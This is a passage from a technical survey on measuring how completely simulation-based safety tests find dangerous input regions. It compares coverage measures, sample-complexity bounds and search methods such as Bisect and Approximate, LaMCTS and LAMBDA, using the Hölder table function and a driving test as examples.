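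Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, object that a small value of either measure does not guarantee that the estimate contains the whole set. They study the set where f equals a given level, and require the estimate to contain all of it and to include only inputs whose scores lie within ε of that level. The matching requirement for the coverage problem is

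{f > δ} ⊆ M ⊆ {f > δ − ε}.

With δ = 18 and ε = 1, M must contain all four circles of radius 0.35 and may extend to a radius of about 0.47, where the score is 17. The test is pass-or-fail, so M fails if it misses even the smallest region. The test also measures false alarms by score, so M may include an input that scores 17.9 however far it is from a region.

Sorokin and colleagues avoid the marked map altogether. Their *Coverage Inverted Distance*, or CID, uses the set A of failures that a search has found and a reference set Z, which contains the failing points of a separate grid of tests:

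CID = (1/|Z|) × the sum, over every z in Z, of the distance from z to the nearest point of A.

A lower CID is better. In the paper's example, which has two failing regions in a square of side 1, a search with a handful of points in each region has a CID of 0.163. A search with many points in one region and none in the other has a CID of 0.237, and one with well-spread points in both has a CID of 0.084. A sparse search of both regions therefore scores better than a thorough search of one, at least when the regions are of similar size. Because CID is an average, missing a tiny region hardly affects it.

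*Fill distance* replaces that average with a maximum: it is the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest evaluated input, so a missed region shows up however small it is. Malkomes, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Pareto Efficient Frontier*, used it together with a measure of *neighbourhood volume*, which they call coverage recall. An evaluated input covers everything within a distance r of it, and

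coverage recall = (volume of the region within r of an evaluated input) / (volume of the whole region).

This needs no interpolator, but the tester has to choose r. Suppose a search evaluates the four corner peaks of the Hölder table function and nothing else nearby. With r = 0.1 it covers 8% of the solution set, and with r = 0.35 practically all of it. Malkomes and colleagues suggest basing r on the accuracy of the simulator or the tolerance of the manufacturing process, so that inputs closer than r are practically the same. Sorokin and colleagues describe a version for failures, used by Nabhan and colleagues (2019), that measures the share of failing grid points within a fixed distance of a found failure.

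Malkomes and colleagues searched for good engineering designs rather than failures, but their work shows how much results can differ between measures. On one design problem with four parameters, three search rules found almost the same number of satisfactory designs.

| Search rule | Satisfactory designs found | Coverage recall | Fill distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected coverage improvement | 101 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
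| Entropy inside the region | 100 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| One-step active search | 102 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The first rule has the highest coverage recall, as expected, because it picks each input for the neighbourhood volume that input is likely to add. It does slightly worse than the second rule on fill distance. If only successes were counted, the three rules would appear equal.

In *Bayesian Active Search on Parameter Space*, Diaz, Cerro and colleagues (2024) ran a related search ten times on a test function with two parameters, using 2,200 evaluations each time. On average, about 95% of the evaluations met the constraints, but in one plotted run the search missed a small piece of the satisfactory region. The researchers tracked only the number and share of satisfactory inputs, which could not have revealed the missed piece.

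### Measures that need no true solution set

All the measures so far compare a search's results with the true regions, or with a dense grid of tests that approximates them. This is easy for a formula that computes quickly, but for a simulator it can take longer than the search itself. Sorokin and colleagues needed 15,625 runs and about 43 hours to build the reference set for their parking tests. They still could not confirm that the grid had touched every region, because a region might fit between the grid points. They recommend CID for comparing algorithms on manageable systems, and do not propose it for testing in general.

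Testers without a reference set often report the *diversity* of the failures they have found. The commonest score is the mean distance between pairs of them:

mean pairwise distance = (total distance over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that the mean pairwise distance can be higher for clustered points than for evenly spread ones. Their example uses 16 points in a square of side 1. If four points are placed at each corner, 24 of the 120 pairs are at distance 0, 64 are at distance 1 and 32 are at distance 1.41, so the mean is 0.91, the highest possible value. If the points are spread evenly over the square, the mean is only 0.71. The minimum pairwise distance is also flawed, because one duplicate reduces it to zero however well the other points are spread.

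Mironov and Prokhorenkova reviewed many such scores against three requirements. Moving points further apart must raise the score, a duplicate must be worse than a new point, and small changes in distance must not make the score jump. They found that none of the existing scores met all three and constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

Diversity scores compare the failures found with one another, so even a perfect score would not measure coverage. The score would be the same whether the search had missed no regions or nine out of ten. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, but the distinction, which Sorokin and colleagues draw, is essential to the coverage problem.

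Other testers group failures into clusters and count the clusters. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, grouped roughly 200 distinct failures of each system into about 12 patterns. Such a count is easier to interpret than a mean distance, but the total number of patterns is unknown, so 12 could be nearly all of them or a small part.

*SimFusion* (2026), another method for testing automated driving, combines a fast, rough simulator with a slow, detailed one. To compare it with its rivals, the paper pools the failures from every method, clusters them by features such as speed and smallest time to collision, and measures each method's coverage as the share of clusters it reached. The paper also computes the *entropy* of each method's failures, which is high when the failures are spread evenly over clusters. These are the results for an emergency-braking test.

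| Method | Failures per run | Clusters reached | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough simulator only | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Surrogate-assisted search | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The surrogate-assisted search found twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but in far fewer clusters. It also had the highest entropy and the lowest coverage of the four methods, presumably because it spread its failures evenly over the few clusters it reached. The pooled share is the more useful figure here, but it is only relative. The pool excludes any cluster that every method missed, so a method can reach 100% without finding all the clusters.

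A tester can also measure how much of the input space the tests have visited, regardless of whether they found failures. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) divided the inputs of a robot's software into 5,075 cells and counted those with at least one test. One strategy visited every cell by design, yet missed four of the failure patterns that other tests revealed. Two inputs in the same cell can produce different behaviour, so visiting every cell does not guarantee finding every failure.

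### Four test cases

The following cases compare the main measures on a square of side 10 with two dangerous discs, centred at (2, 5) and (8, 5). Each disc has a radius of 1, and together they fill 6.3% of the square. The only exception is the first case, where the right-hand disc has a radius of 0.1 and makes up 1% of the dangerous area.

- **Small region missed.** The tester evaluates a great many inputs in the left disc, maps it perfectly and never goes near the small one.
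- **Everything marked.** The tester evaluates nothing and marks the whole square as dangerous.
- **One hit each.** The tester evaluates the centre of each disc, and otherwise only inputs far outside them. As in the Hölder example, interpolation marks 15% of each disc.
- **One region filled.** The tester fills the left disc with evaluations, maps it perfectly and never goes near the right disc, which is just as large.

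For the weighted recall, we assume that inputs in the right disc are 100 times as likely in real use as inputs in the left. The neighbourhood volume uses r = 0.2. A dash means the measure has no value because the tester has no evaluated inputs.

| Measure | Small region missed | Everything marked | One hit each | One region filled | Needs the true set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.99 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Yes |
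| Precision | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| F2 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Region recall | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Weighted recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Symmetric difference (area) | 0.03 | 93.7 | 5.3 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Hausdorff distance | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| CID | 0.05 | – | 0.67 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Fill distance | 5.1 | – | 1.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Neighbourhood volume | 0.99 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 | Yes |
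| Mean pairwise distance | 0.9 | – | 6.0 | 0.9 | No |

In the first case, F2 stays at 0.99 even though the search missed half of the regions. If the small region it missed is a rare variant of a known failure, 0.99 is a fair score. If that region has a separate cause, or its inputs are common in real use, 0.99 is badly misleading and the weighted recall of 0.50 is more accurate.

F2 also ranks the tester who marked everything (0.25) above the one who hit both regions (0.18), even though marking everything taught the tester nothing about the system. The tester who hit both regions now knows where to look and could map both discs with a few more runs. Region recall ranks these two testers correctly, but it gives the same score to the first case and the last, where the missed disc is 100 times as large.

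The Hausdorff distance is about 5 both for missing a speck and for marking the entire square. The mean pairwise distance is the same in the first and last cases because it uses only the evaluations in the left disc, which are the same in both. The search with only two hits has the best mean pairwise distance.

Malkomes and colleagues say that no single criterion is sufficient for their problem, and the table supports the same view for this one. Recall, precision and region recall together would distinguish all four cases, but they would not measure how likely the missed inputs are.

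### Choosing a measure

Region recall measures how completely a search has located the regions, and it suits cases where engineers can investigate a region from one known point. If they need to know which inputs to avoid, a study can measure the map's recall and precision, and combine them as F2 to produce a single ranking. Neighbourhood volume or CID is better for studying search methods alone, because both leave out the interpolator.

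A regulator who wants to know how much of the risk in real use remains undiscovered needs recall weighted by probability. Fill distance is the largest distance between any dangerous input and the nearest tested input. Diversity scores and cluster counts help engineers choose a varied set of failures to study, and clustering the pooled failures from several methods can show which method found more kinds of failure.

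All the measures in this group except those last three need the true solution set or a good substitute for it. Researchers can therefore compute them on a benchmark, or on a system they can test on a dense grid. A tester who can run only a limited number of tests on a new system has to rely on indirect evidence, which consists of the method's results on benchmarks that may be unlike the new system and statistical estimates of what the tests have missed.

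## How many evaluations coverage takes

*Random search* draws each input uniformly at random from Ω and does not use the scores. The number of evaluations it needs is easy to calculate, so it is a good baseline for more sophisticated methods.

### Random search on the Hölder table function

At a threshold of 18, the Hölder table function has four dangerous regions, each filling about 0.1% of the square. In the calculations below, we use p = 0.00098 for each region's share, which comes from fitting the ellipse to ln f instead of f.

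If a random point lands in a given region with probability p, then N random points all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For 1,500 points this is e^(−1.47) = 0.23, so the chance of at least one hit is 0.77. Hits on the four regions are almost independent, so the chance of hitting all four is about 0.77⁴, or 35%.

The average number of points needed to hit all four regions is the sum of the averages for each new hit. Before any region has been hit, a new point lands in one of the four with probability 4p, so the first hit takes 1/(4p) = 255 points on average. The second takes 1/(3p) = 340 more, the third 510 and the fourth 1,020. The total is about 2,100, and nearly half of those points are needed for the last region.

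To be 99% certain of hitting all four regions, a tester needs a 0.99^(1/4) = 0.9975 chance of hitting each one. The chance of missing a given region, e^(−pN), must then be 0.0025, so pN is 5.99 and N is about 6,100.

These figures cover only hitting the regions. Wu and colleagues found that random search needed around 50,000 points to reach an F2 score of 0.95 on this function, eight times as many as it takes to be 99% certain of hitting every region. Each region is only 0.7 across. With 1,500 points, neighbouring points are roughly 0.5 apart and each region contains one or two. With 50,000 points, they are roughly 0.09 apart and each region contains about 49.

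The map needs this density because the top of each region is shaped like a dome, and linear interpolation approximates it with flat triangles that lie below the surface. The gap between the dome and the triangles grows with the square of the distance between points. In two dimensions that square is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of points, so halving the part of the region that the map leaves out takes about twice as many points. At 12 seconds per evaluation, as in the driving test, 6,100 evaluations would take about 20 hours and 50,000 would take about a week.

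Larger regions are much cheaper. In the driving test itself, where the critical areas fill a large part of the space, random search passed an F2 of 0.9 within 5,000 runs. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since the full grid took only 10,000.)

### Adding dimensions

Suppose that a dangerous region is a ball of radius 0.35 somewhere in a box of side 20, and that the tester wants to be sure of hitting it wherever it is. A regular grid will do this if no input is more than 0.35 from a grid point. The inputs furthest from any grid point are at the corners of the grid's cells. In d dimensions, a cell of side s has its corners s√d/2 from its centre, so s can be at most 0.7/√d, and the grid needs about

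(20√d / 0.7)^d

points. The table compares this with the number of random points that have a 99% chance of hitting one particular ball.

| Dimensions | Grid points, certain to hit any ball | Random points, 99% chance of hitting one ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| 4 | 11 million | 10 million |
| 5 | 1.1 billion | 530 million |
| 6 | 120 billion | 31 billion |

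In two dimensions, a grid works better than random sampling. A grid of 1,600 points is sure to hit all four regions of the Hölder table function, while 1,500 random points hit all four about a third of the time. Random points clump and leave gaps, and *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022) warns that uniform random sampling also covers high-dimensional sets poorly.

From four dimensions upwards, though, the random column has the smaller numbers. Random sampling gives only a 99% chance of hitting any one ball, while the grid is certain to hit every ball, and that certainty takes many more evaluations as dimensions are added. The corners of a cell are √3 times as far from its centre as a typical point of the cell is, so a grid fine enough for the corners is much finer than most of the box needs. *Efficient quantization and weak covering of high dimensional cubes* (2020) proves that, for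 one family of designs, the ball radius needed to cover any fixed share of the cube below 100%, such as 99.9%, approaches 1/√3 of the radius needed to cover all of it as the number of dimensions grows. The paper advises against trying to cover the cube's corners. A safety tester may be unable to follow this advice, since extreme combinations of settings lie in the corners, and so do all four regions of the Hölder table function.

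Neither column is practical in five dimensions. Wu and colleagues tested this with Ripples, a function they designed with one tall peak per dimension and many low ones. In five dimensions, neither random search nor a Sobol sequence, which spreads its points more evenly, found any of the five regions in 50,000 evaluations. The researchers then ran both methods for 100 million evaluations and estimated from the results that the methods would need about 300 million to match the F2 score that the researchers' own method, LAMBDA, reached in 50,000. At 12 seconds each, 300 million evaluations would take 114 years.

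### What can hide between samples

The grid calculation assumed that every region contains a ball of radius 0.35, but a tester with a real black box cannot count on this. Suppose that N evaluations have all come out safe. Any input the tester did not evaluate has a ball around it that contains none of the N inputs. Changing f only inside that ball, so that it rises to a narrow peak above δ, gives a new function with the same N scores. The tester therefore cannot tell the two functions apart, although only the original has an empty solution set. The peak can even be smooth, provided that it is steep enough.

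A method that chooses its inputs from earlier scores does no better, because it gets the same scores for both functions and so makes the same choices. Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the input space contains M tiny balls that do not overlap. A run of N evaluations can touch at most N of them, so at least one ball has a chance of N/M or less of being touched. For any fixed N, we can make M large enough that the search will almost certainly miss a needle in that ball. Without a limit on how fast f can change, no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that the search has missed nothing.

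The usual limit is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y)

for all inputs x and y. It caps the steepness of f. Suppose that a region's highest score is δ + h. Moving away from that peak, the score falls by at most L per unit of distance, so it stays above δ for a distance of at least h/L. That is the smallest radius such a region can have, except where the sides of Ω cut it off. If every input lies closer than h/L to a sample, one of the samples must land in the region. A region that barely exceeds the threshold has a tiny h and can still be as small as you like.

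The steepest slope of the Hölder table function is about 29, near the corners of the square. At a threshold of 15, the thin strips on the sides exceed the threshold by at most 1.3, so they must be at least 1.3/29, or about 0.04, deep, which matches their actual depth. At a threshold of 18, the corner regions exceed the threshold by at most h = 1.21, which guarantees a radius of only 0.042, although the real radius is 0.35. A tester who knew only the slope limit would need a grid of about 115,000 points to be sure of hitting the corner regions, compared with 1,600 for a tester who knew the real radius.

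A limit on curvature gives a better guarantee. At a peak inside Ω the slope is zero, so if the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance, the score falls by at most Kr²/2 over a distance r. The radius is then at least √(2h/K). Near the corner peaks K is about 20, which gives a radius of 0.35, the true value. The guaranteed radius is proportional to √h rather than h, which is why smoother functions take fewer evaluations.

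L and K are hard to know. The steepest slope between two recorded inputs gives only a lower bound on L, because the slope would be steeper around an undiscovered needle. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise states that, unless every input has been sampled, the data can give a lower confidence bound on L but no upper bound. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) adds that estimating L from random samples gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. An upper bound has to come from outside the tests, for example from the physics of braking.

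### Bisect and Approximate

If L is known, an evaluation that scores y, below the threshold δ, rules out danger within a distance of (δ − y)/L. On the Hölder table function with a threshold of 18, a score of 0 rules out danger within a radius of 0.62, while a score of 17 does so only within 0.03. A good method should therefore sample densely only where scores are close to the threshold.

Bachoc and colleagues turned this idea into a family of algorithms called Bisect and Approximate. These look for the level set {f = a}, the border where f equals a chosen level a. The output S must meet the containment requirement described earlier, which they call an *ε-approximation*:

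{f = a} ⊆ S ⊆ {|f − a| ≤ ε}.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Scale Ω to a cube of side 1, and keep that cube.
2. In round i, cut every kept cube into 2^d equal cubes of side 2^(−i).
3. Evaluate f at k points in each new cube.
4. Use these scores to build a simple function g that approximates f within the cube.
5. Discard the cube if g differs from a by more than b × 2^(−βi) at every point of it.
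6. Return to step 2. The current estimate S consists of the inputs in the cubes kept in the last completed round where g is within that round's tolerance of a.

The error of g in a cube of side s must be at most b × s^β, where b and β are numbers that describe its accuracy. If f has a limited slope, the algorithm can evaluate f only at the centre of each cube and use that score as g throughout the cube, which gives β = 1. If the slope changes at a limited rate, the algorithm can evaluate f at the corners and interpolate between them, which gives β = 2.

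To prove that this works, let z be a point on the border, where f(z) = a. In every round, g(z) differs from f(z) by no more than the tolerance, so step 5 keeps the cube that contains z, and no part of the border is lost. For any input x in S, g(x) is within the tolerance of a and f(x) is within the tolerance of g(x), so f(x) is within twice the tolerance of a. The tolerance shrinks in every round, so this bound eventually falls below ε.

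For coverage, the tester wants the whole dangerous set, including its interior. Bachoc and colleagues note that it is enough to replace the absolute value with a one-sided test that discards a cube only if g is too far below the threshold. The same guarantees hold. A tester could also stop cutting any cube where g is safely above the threshold, since everything in it is dangerous.

On the Hölder table function, with a slope limit of 29 and a threshold of 18, the algorithm discards nothing until the fifth round. The highest score a cube can contain is its centre score plus 29 times the distance from its centre to a corner. In the fourth round the cubes are 1.25 wide, which adds 25.6 to the centre score, so even a cube with a centre score of 0 has to stay. The fifth round discards the cubes whose centres score below 5.2. By then the algorithm has used 1,364 evaluations on what amounts to a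 series of uniform grids. In the eighth round it can discard every cube with a centre score below 16.4, and the search narrows to the four corners of the domain.

### Coverage compared with optimisation

A border is larger than a set of peaks. Bachoc and colleagues measure size by the *packing number*, the largest number of points that fit in a set with every pair more than r apart. They prove that if f is continuous and a lies strictly between its lowest and highest values, the packing number of the level set {f = a} is at least a constant times (1/r)^(d−1), so by this measure the level set has at least d − 1 dimensions.

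Some low-scoring input has a small ball around it where f is below a, and some high-scoring input has a small ball around it where f is above a. Every line from the first ball to the second must cross the level a somewhere, and parallel lines more than r apart cross it at points more than r apart. A bundle of these parallel lines has a (d − 1)-dimensional cross-section, so it can hold about (1/r)^(d−1) lines with that spacing.

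The set of maximisers, by contrast, is typically finite. The Hölder table function has four tallest peaks, and this number stays the same at any spacing. At a threshold of 18, the borders of its four regions have a total length of about 8.8, which fits roughly 88 points at a spacing of 0.1 and 880 at 0.01. In five dimensions, each tenfold reduction in spacing would multiply the number of border points by 10,000.

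One might expect coverage to be harder than optimisation in every case. In the worst case it isn't. For the level set, Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations needed is of order

(1/ε)^(d/β),

and that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee better. Their proof is the needle argument with a limit on steepness. Let f be 0 everywhere and let the level be 0, so that S has to be the entire cube. Now add one bump of height 2ε. S must leave out the top of the bump, because the score there is too far from 0. The smoothness limit makes each bump at least about ε^(1/β) wide, so there are about (1/ε)^(d/β) separate places to put one. A method with fewer evaluations than that leaves some place untouched. It sees only zeros whether or not a bump is there, returns the same S, and is wrong in one of the two cases.

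With β = 1, the number of evaluations is of order (1/ε)^d, as it is for worst-case optimisation. *Every Call is Precious* (Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that the best achievable worst-case error after n evaluations shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it in five dimensions takes 32 times as many evaluations. A plain grid achieves this rate for both coverage and optimisation. *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* goes further, citing a theorem of A. G. Sukharev.

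This 2020 paper reports that spreading n evaluations so that no input is far from an evaluated point gives the best worst-case result for optimisation of any strategy with n evaluations, including those that react to earlier scores.

Finding a maximum and finding a level set differ in their favourable cases. If f falls away steadily on all sides of a single peak, each round of cutting leaves only a few cubes that could contain the maximum, so each halving of the error takes a fixed number of evaluations and the total is of order log(1/ε). Bachoc and colleagues give the range for optimisation as roughly log(1/ε) to (1/ε)^d, depending on the shape of f around its peak. For a level set, the favourable case is a clean border with only a thin layer of inputs around it that score close to a, as happens when f is convex. Even then, with β = 2, the number of evaluations is of order (1/ε)^((d−1)/2),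 and Bachoc and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a better rate for convex functions of this kind.

The table shows what happens to the number of evaluations when the tester makes ε ten times smaller.

| Problem | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, limited slope, worst case | × 100 | × 100,000 |
| Level set, limited slope, worst case | × 100 | × 100,000 |
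| Level set, limited curvature, worst case | × 10 | × 320 |
| Level set, limited curvature, favourable case | × 3.2 | × 100 |
| Optimisation, favourable case | a fixed number more | a fixed number more |

If the search adapts to the scores, the number of evaluations needed for coverage thus grows as it would in d − 1 dimensions instead of d. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, reach the same conclusion with a different measure of error, the volume of inputs placed on the wrong side of the border. Their algorithm also refines a grid only near the border, but it allows for noisy scores. With exact scores and interpolation between corners, cutting the error tenfold in five dimensions takes about 320 times as much work on a uniform grid and 100 times as much on the adaptive one.

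Both grids take far more work when the scores are noisy. If each score is an average over repeated runs, the number of runs per score has to grow as the cells shrink, and the same tenfold improvement takes about 32,000 times the work on a uniform grid and 10,000 times on the adaptive one. Croci and colleagues checked their predicted rates on test functions in two and three dimensions and on a model of a beam of uncertain stiffness, for which they mapped the shapes and loads where the chance of bending too far exceeds 5%. The measured work matched the predictions in all three cases.

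Their algorithm starts from a fairly fine uniform grid. The fineness of this grid matters more for coverage than the later refinement, because the algorithm refines only where its current approximation is close to the threshold. If a region fits between the initial grid points and the scores around it are low, the algorithm may never evaluate a point inside it.

### Planning a budget

A tester can also use the grid formula to calculate how large a region must be for a given budget to guarantee a hit. In a square of side 20, a grid of 1,500 points is sure to hit any disc with a radius of at least about 0.37. In a five-dimensional box with the same side, 1,500 points are sure to hit only balls with a radius of at least about 5.2, more than a quarter of the side. The tester can find smaller regions only by luck or by using nearby scores to guide the search.

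The choice of parameters therefore affects the number of evaluations more than the choice of search method does, at least when coverage must be guaranteed. Fixing a parameter can make a grid small enough to run, but it can also make the search miss regions.

The number of evaluations also depends on the score. Time to collision shrinks gradually as a crash gets closer, so even safe runs indicate where the dangerous regions are. A pass/fail score jumps between two constant values, so it has no Lipschitz constant and a safe run gives no information about nearby inputs.

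Fourati and colleagues play down the worst cases because, they argue, the functions behind them are often spikes on an almost constant background and have limited practical relevance. That seems fair for optimisation in general. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) confirm in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* that sequential methods can optimise more benign functions with far fewer evaluations than a grid, although certifying the answer can take many more. The argument is weaker for safety testing, because a well-engineered system that behaves safely almost everywhere and fails in one small pocket looks a lot like a spike on a constant background, particularly if its score gives little warning of the failure. As engineers fix the large, obvious failure regions, the remaining function gets closer to the worst case.

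## Searching by dividing the space: LaMCTS and LAMBDA

To find dangerous regions with fewer evaluations than a grid, a search has to use earlier scores to choose new inputs. Wu and colleagues designed LAMBDA for this purpose by modifying an optimiser called LaMCTS. Both methods divide the input space into parts, estimate how promising each part is, and take the next inputs from the most promising ones. LaMCTS tends to concentrate its search in one region, and most of the changes in LAMBDA are meant to prevent this.

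### How LaMCTS works

*Learning Search Space Partition for Black-box Optimization using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Wang, Fonseca and Tian, 2020) introduced LaMCTS to find the single best input of a function with many parameters. Monte Carlo tree search is best known from programs that play Go, where each branch of the tree is a possible move. A continuous input space has no fixed list of moves, so each branch in LaMCTS is one side of a boundary that the program learns from its samples.

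1. Evaluate f at some initial inputs.
2. Sort the samples into two clusters with *K-means*, an algorithm that groups points lying close together. It compares both the inputs and their scores. The cluster with the higher average score is "good" and the other is "bad".
3. Fit a boundary between the clusters with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that keeps the boundary as far as possible from both groups. The boundary divides the whole space into a good part and a bad part.
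4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside every part that holds more than a set number of samples. This produces a tree, with the whole space as its root and the undivided parts as its leaves.
5. Start at the root and keep moving to the branch with the higher UCB score until you reach a leaf.
6. Choose new inputs inside that leaf, evaluate them, add the results to the record and return to step 2.

UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*. For a part B inside a larger part A, it is

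UCB(B) = (average score of the samples in B) + 2c_p √(2 ln n_A / n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of samples in A and B. (Wang and colleagues' printed formula divides the average by n_B a second time, which seems to be a slip. This is the version that Wu and colleagues give.) The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as samples accumulate in B and slowly grows while the search samples other parts of A.

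The constant c_p sets the size of the bonus. If c_p is zero, the search always chooses the part with the higher average. Wang and colleagues recommend setting c_p between 1% and 10% of the function's highest score. When they varied it on a simulated running robot, the smallest values gave the worst results, and very large values wasted evaluations on bad parts.

In step 6, LaMCTS passes the chosen leaf to another optimiser, such as Bayesian optimisation or TuRBO. Wang and colleagues found that both optimisers did better inside LaMCTS than alone, especially on functions with many parameters.

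### How sampling bias arises

The exploration bonus depends on how many samples a part holds, but not on its size. Suppose a space with an area of 400 has two parts, B and C, with six samples each, and c_p is 2.

| | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 20 | 380 |
| Samples | 6 | 6 |
| Average score | 12 | 11 |
| Exploration bonus | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| UCB score | 15.64 | 14.64 |

LaMCTS chooses B. Part C is 19 times as large and has hardly been explored, but its bonus is the same.

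The local optimiser places its new samples near the highest point it can find, so B's average rises as the search continues there. Suppose that B contains a peak and that each new sample there scores 19. After 54 more samples, B's average has risen from 12 to 18.3. If the boundary stayed in place, the search would not return to C until it had made about 190,000 evaluations. If the averages had stayed at 12 and 11, B's bonus would have fallen far enough after five more samples for C to have the higher UCB score.

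Because of this *sampling bias*, the average of the samples in B is no longer a fair estimate of the average score across B, since most of the samples come from one small area. The bias also affects the boundaries. Wu and colleagues explain that the clustering step uses a record crowded with samples from the promising area, so it cuts that area into many small fragments and gives too little weight to the rest of the space.

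This is tolerable in optimisation, where finding one peak is enough, but it is a serious fault for coverage because C may contain several other dangerous regions.

### How LAMBDA corrects for density

LAMBDA stands for "latent-action Monte-Carlo beam search with density adaption". It estimates the *sampling density* ρ(x), the number of samples per unit of volume around x, with a *kernel density estimator*. This estimator replaces each sample with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills. The hills are narrow where samples are crowded and wide where samples are sparse.

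Each sample in B then gets a weight inversely proportional to its density:

w(x) = (1/ρ(x)) / (the sum of 1/ρ over all samples in B).

The quantity 1/ρ(x) is roughly the volume that a sample represents, which is smaller where samples are denser. The weighted average therefore estimates the average of f over all of B. If the 54 extra samples in the example all lie within an area of 0.5, their combined weight is only 0.5/20, and the weighted average is 12.2 instead of 18.3. LAMBDA uses the same weights when it clusters the samples and fits the boundary.

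The new UCB score is

UCB_ρ(B) = Σ f(x) w(x) + c_p log_a(ρ_A / ρ_B).

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the weighted mean densities of the samples in A and B. Multiplying out the weights shows that ρ_B is the number of samples in B divided by the sum of their 1/ρ values, so it is roughly the number of samples per unit volume. The logarithm is positive if B is less densely sampled than A and negative if B is more densely sampled. Its base, a, is the density of the most densely sampled part divided by ρ_A.

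In the example, with six samples in each part, the densities are 0.3 for B, 0.016 for C and 0.03 for the whole space, so a is 10. With c_p = 1, the value that Wu and colleagues used on the Hölder table function, the scores are

- B: 12 − 1 = 11
- C: 11 + 0.28 = 11.28

LAMBDA therefore samples C next, where LaMCTS would have chosen B.

The density term works well for choosing between parts with similar averages, but it may take many samples to overcome a large difference. Because of how the base is defined, the penalty for the most densely sampled part is always exactly c_p, however dense that part becomes. The bonus for C keeps growing as samples accumulate elsewhere, but only slowly. If B's average were 13, the search would not choose C until B held about 110 samples, and with an average of 14, B would have to hold about 2,500.

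The right c_p therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Wu and colleagues used 1 for the Hölder table function, 0.8 for a function with scores up to about 1, and 0.25 for the driving test. They give no rule for choosing c_p. Researchers who already know the solution set can try several values and keep the best, but a tester with a new system has no known set to compare the results against.

### Sampling several parts at once

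LaMCTS moves down its tree one branch at a time, so a poor choice near the root rules out every leaf under the branches not taken. LAMBDA removes the intermediate levels, compares all the leaves directly with the whole space, and samples the k highest-scoring leaves. This is a form of *beam search*, which follows several promising branches instead of one, and it lets a tester run k simulations in parallel. However, the k leaves can all be neighbours, because the rule does not require them to lie in different regions.

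In two dimensions, LAMBDA draws points and keeps those that fall inside the chosen leaf. This becomes inefficient in higher dimensions, where even a small leaf can contain a lot of empty space, so LAMBDA instead passes the leaf to a local optimiser, as LaMCTS does.

With Bayesian optimisation, LAMBDA places a small cube of evenly spread candidates around each earlier sample and widens it until some candidates fall outside the leaf. It discards those, and a statistical model picks the most promising of the rest. With TuRBO, LAMBDA first estimates the outer limits of the leaf, then starts a local search in a box with sides 0.8 times as long, centred on the best sample so far. The local search ends when the box shrinks below a set size.

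### A score without a threshold

LAMBDA's formulas for choosing inputs do not include the threshold δ. The search looks for parts of the input space with a high average score, and the tester uses δ only afterwards, to draw the map. On the Hölder table function, LAMBDA would choose the same inputs whether δ was 18 or 15.

This has two drawbacks. Inside a dangerous region, the search favours points near the peak, but mapping the region requires finding its edges. A small region also barely changes the average score of a large part. For example, one corner region of the Hölder table function has an area of 0.38 and an average score of about 18.6. If it lay in a part with an area of 20 where everything else averaged 3, it would raise the part's average by only 0.3. LAMBDA would give that part little priority unless an early sample landed on or near the peak.

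### The three experiments

Wu and colleagues compared LAMBDA with seven other methods: random search, a Sobol sequence, a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, Bayesian optimisation, TuRBO and LaMCTS. They ran each method ten times, with a few exceptions, and measured the F2 score of the resulting map.

| | Hölder table | Ripples | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Evaluation budget | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
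| Initial Sobol points for LAMBDA | 256 | 1,024 | 64 |
| c_p for LAMBDA | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Average F2 of LAMBDA | above 0.95 after 1,500 evaluations | 0.98 | 0.96 |

#### The Hölder table function

LAMBDA's average F2 score passed 0.95 within 1,500 evaluations and stayed above it. Random search needed about 50,000, which is where the "33 times faster" in the paper's abstract comes from. Liu and colleagues had already reported the same speed-up in the 2022 preprint.

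LaMCTS stayed at about 0.25. A perfect map of one region out of four scores 0.29, so this result is consistent with a search that gets stuck at a single peak. TuRBO did best among the other methods, but its results varied widely, and its best run only matched LAMBDA's worst.

Standard Bayesian optimisation reached all four regions but became slow. Once it had 2,000 samples, it took more than a minute to propose the next batch, and Wu and colleagues regard its later results as no longer meaningful because they took so long. That judgement is reasonable for a formula that computes instantly, but less so for a simulator. A batch of 50 driving tests at 12 seconds each takes ten minutes, so an extra minute of planning would hardly matter.

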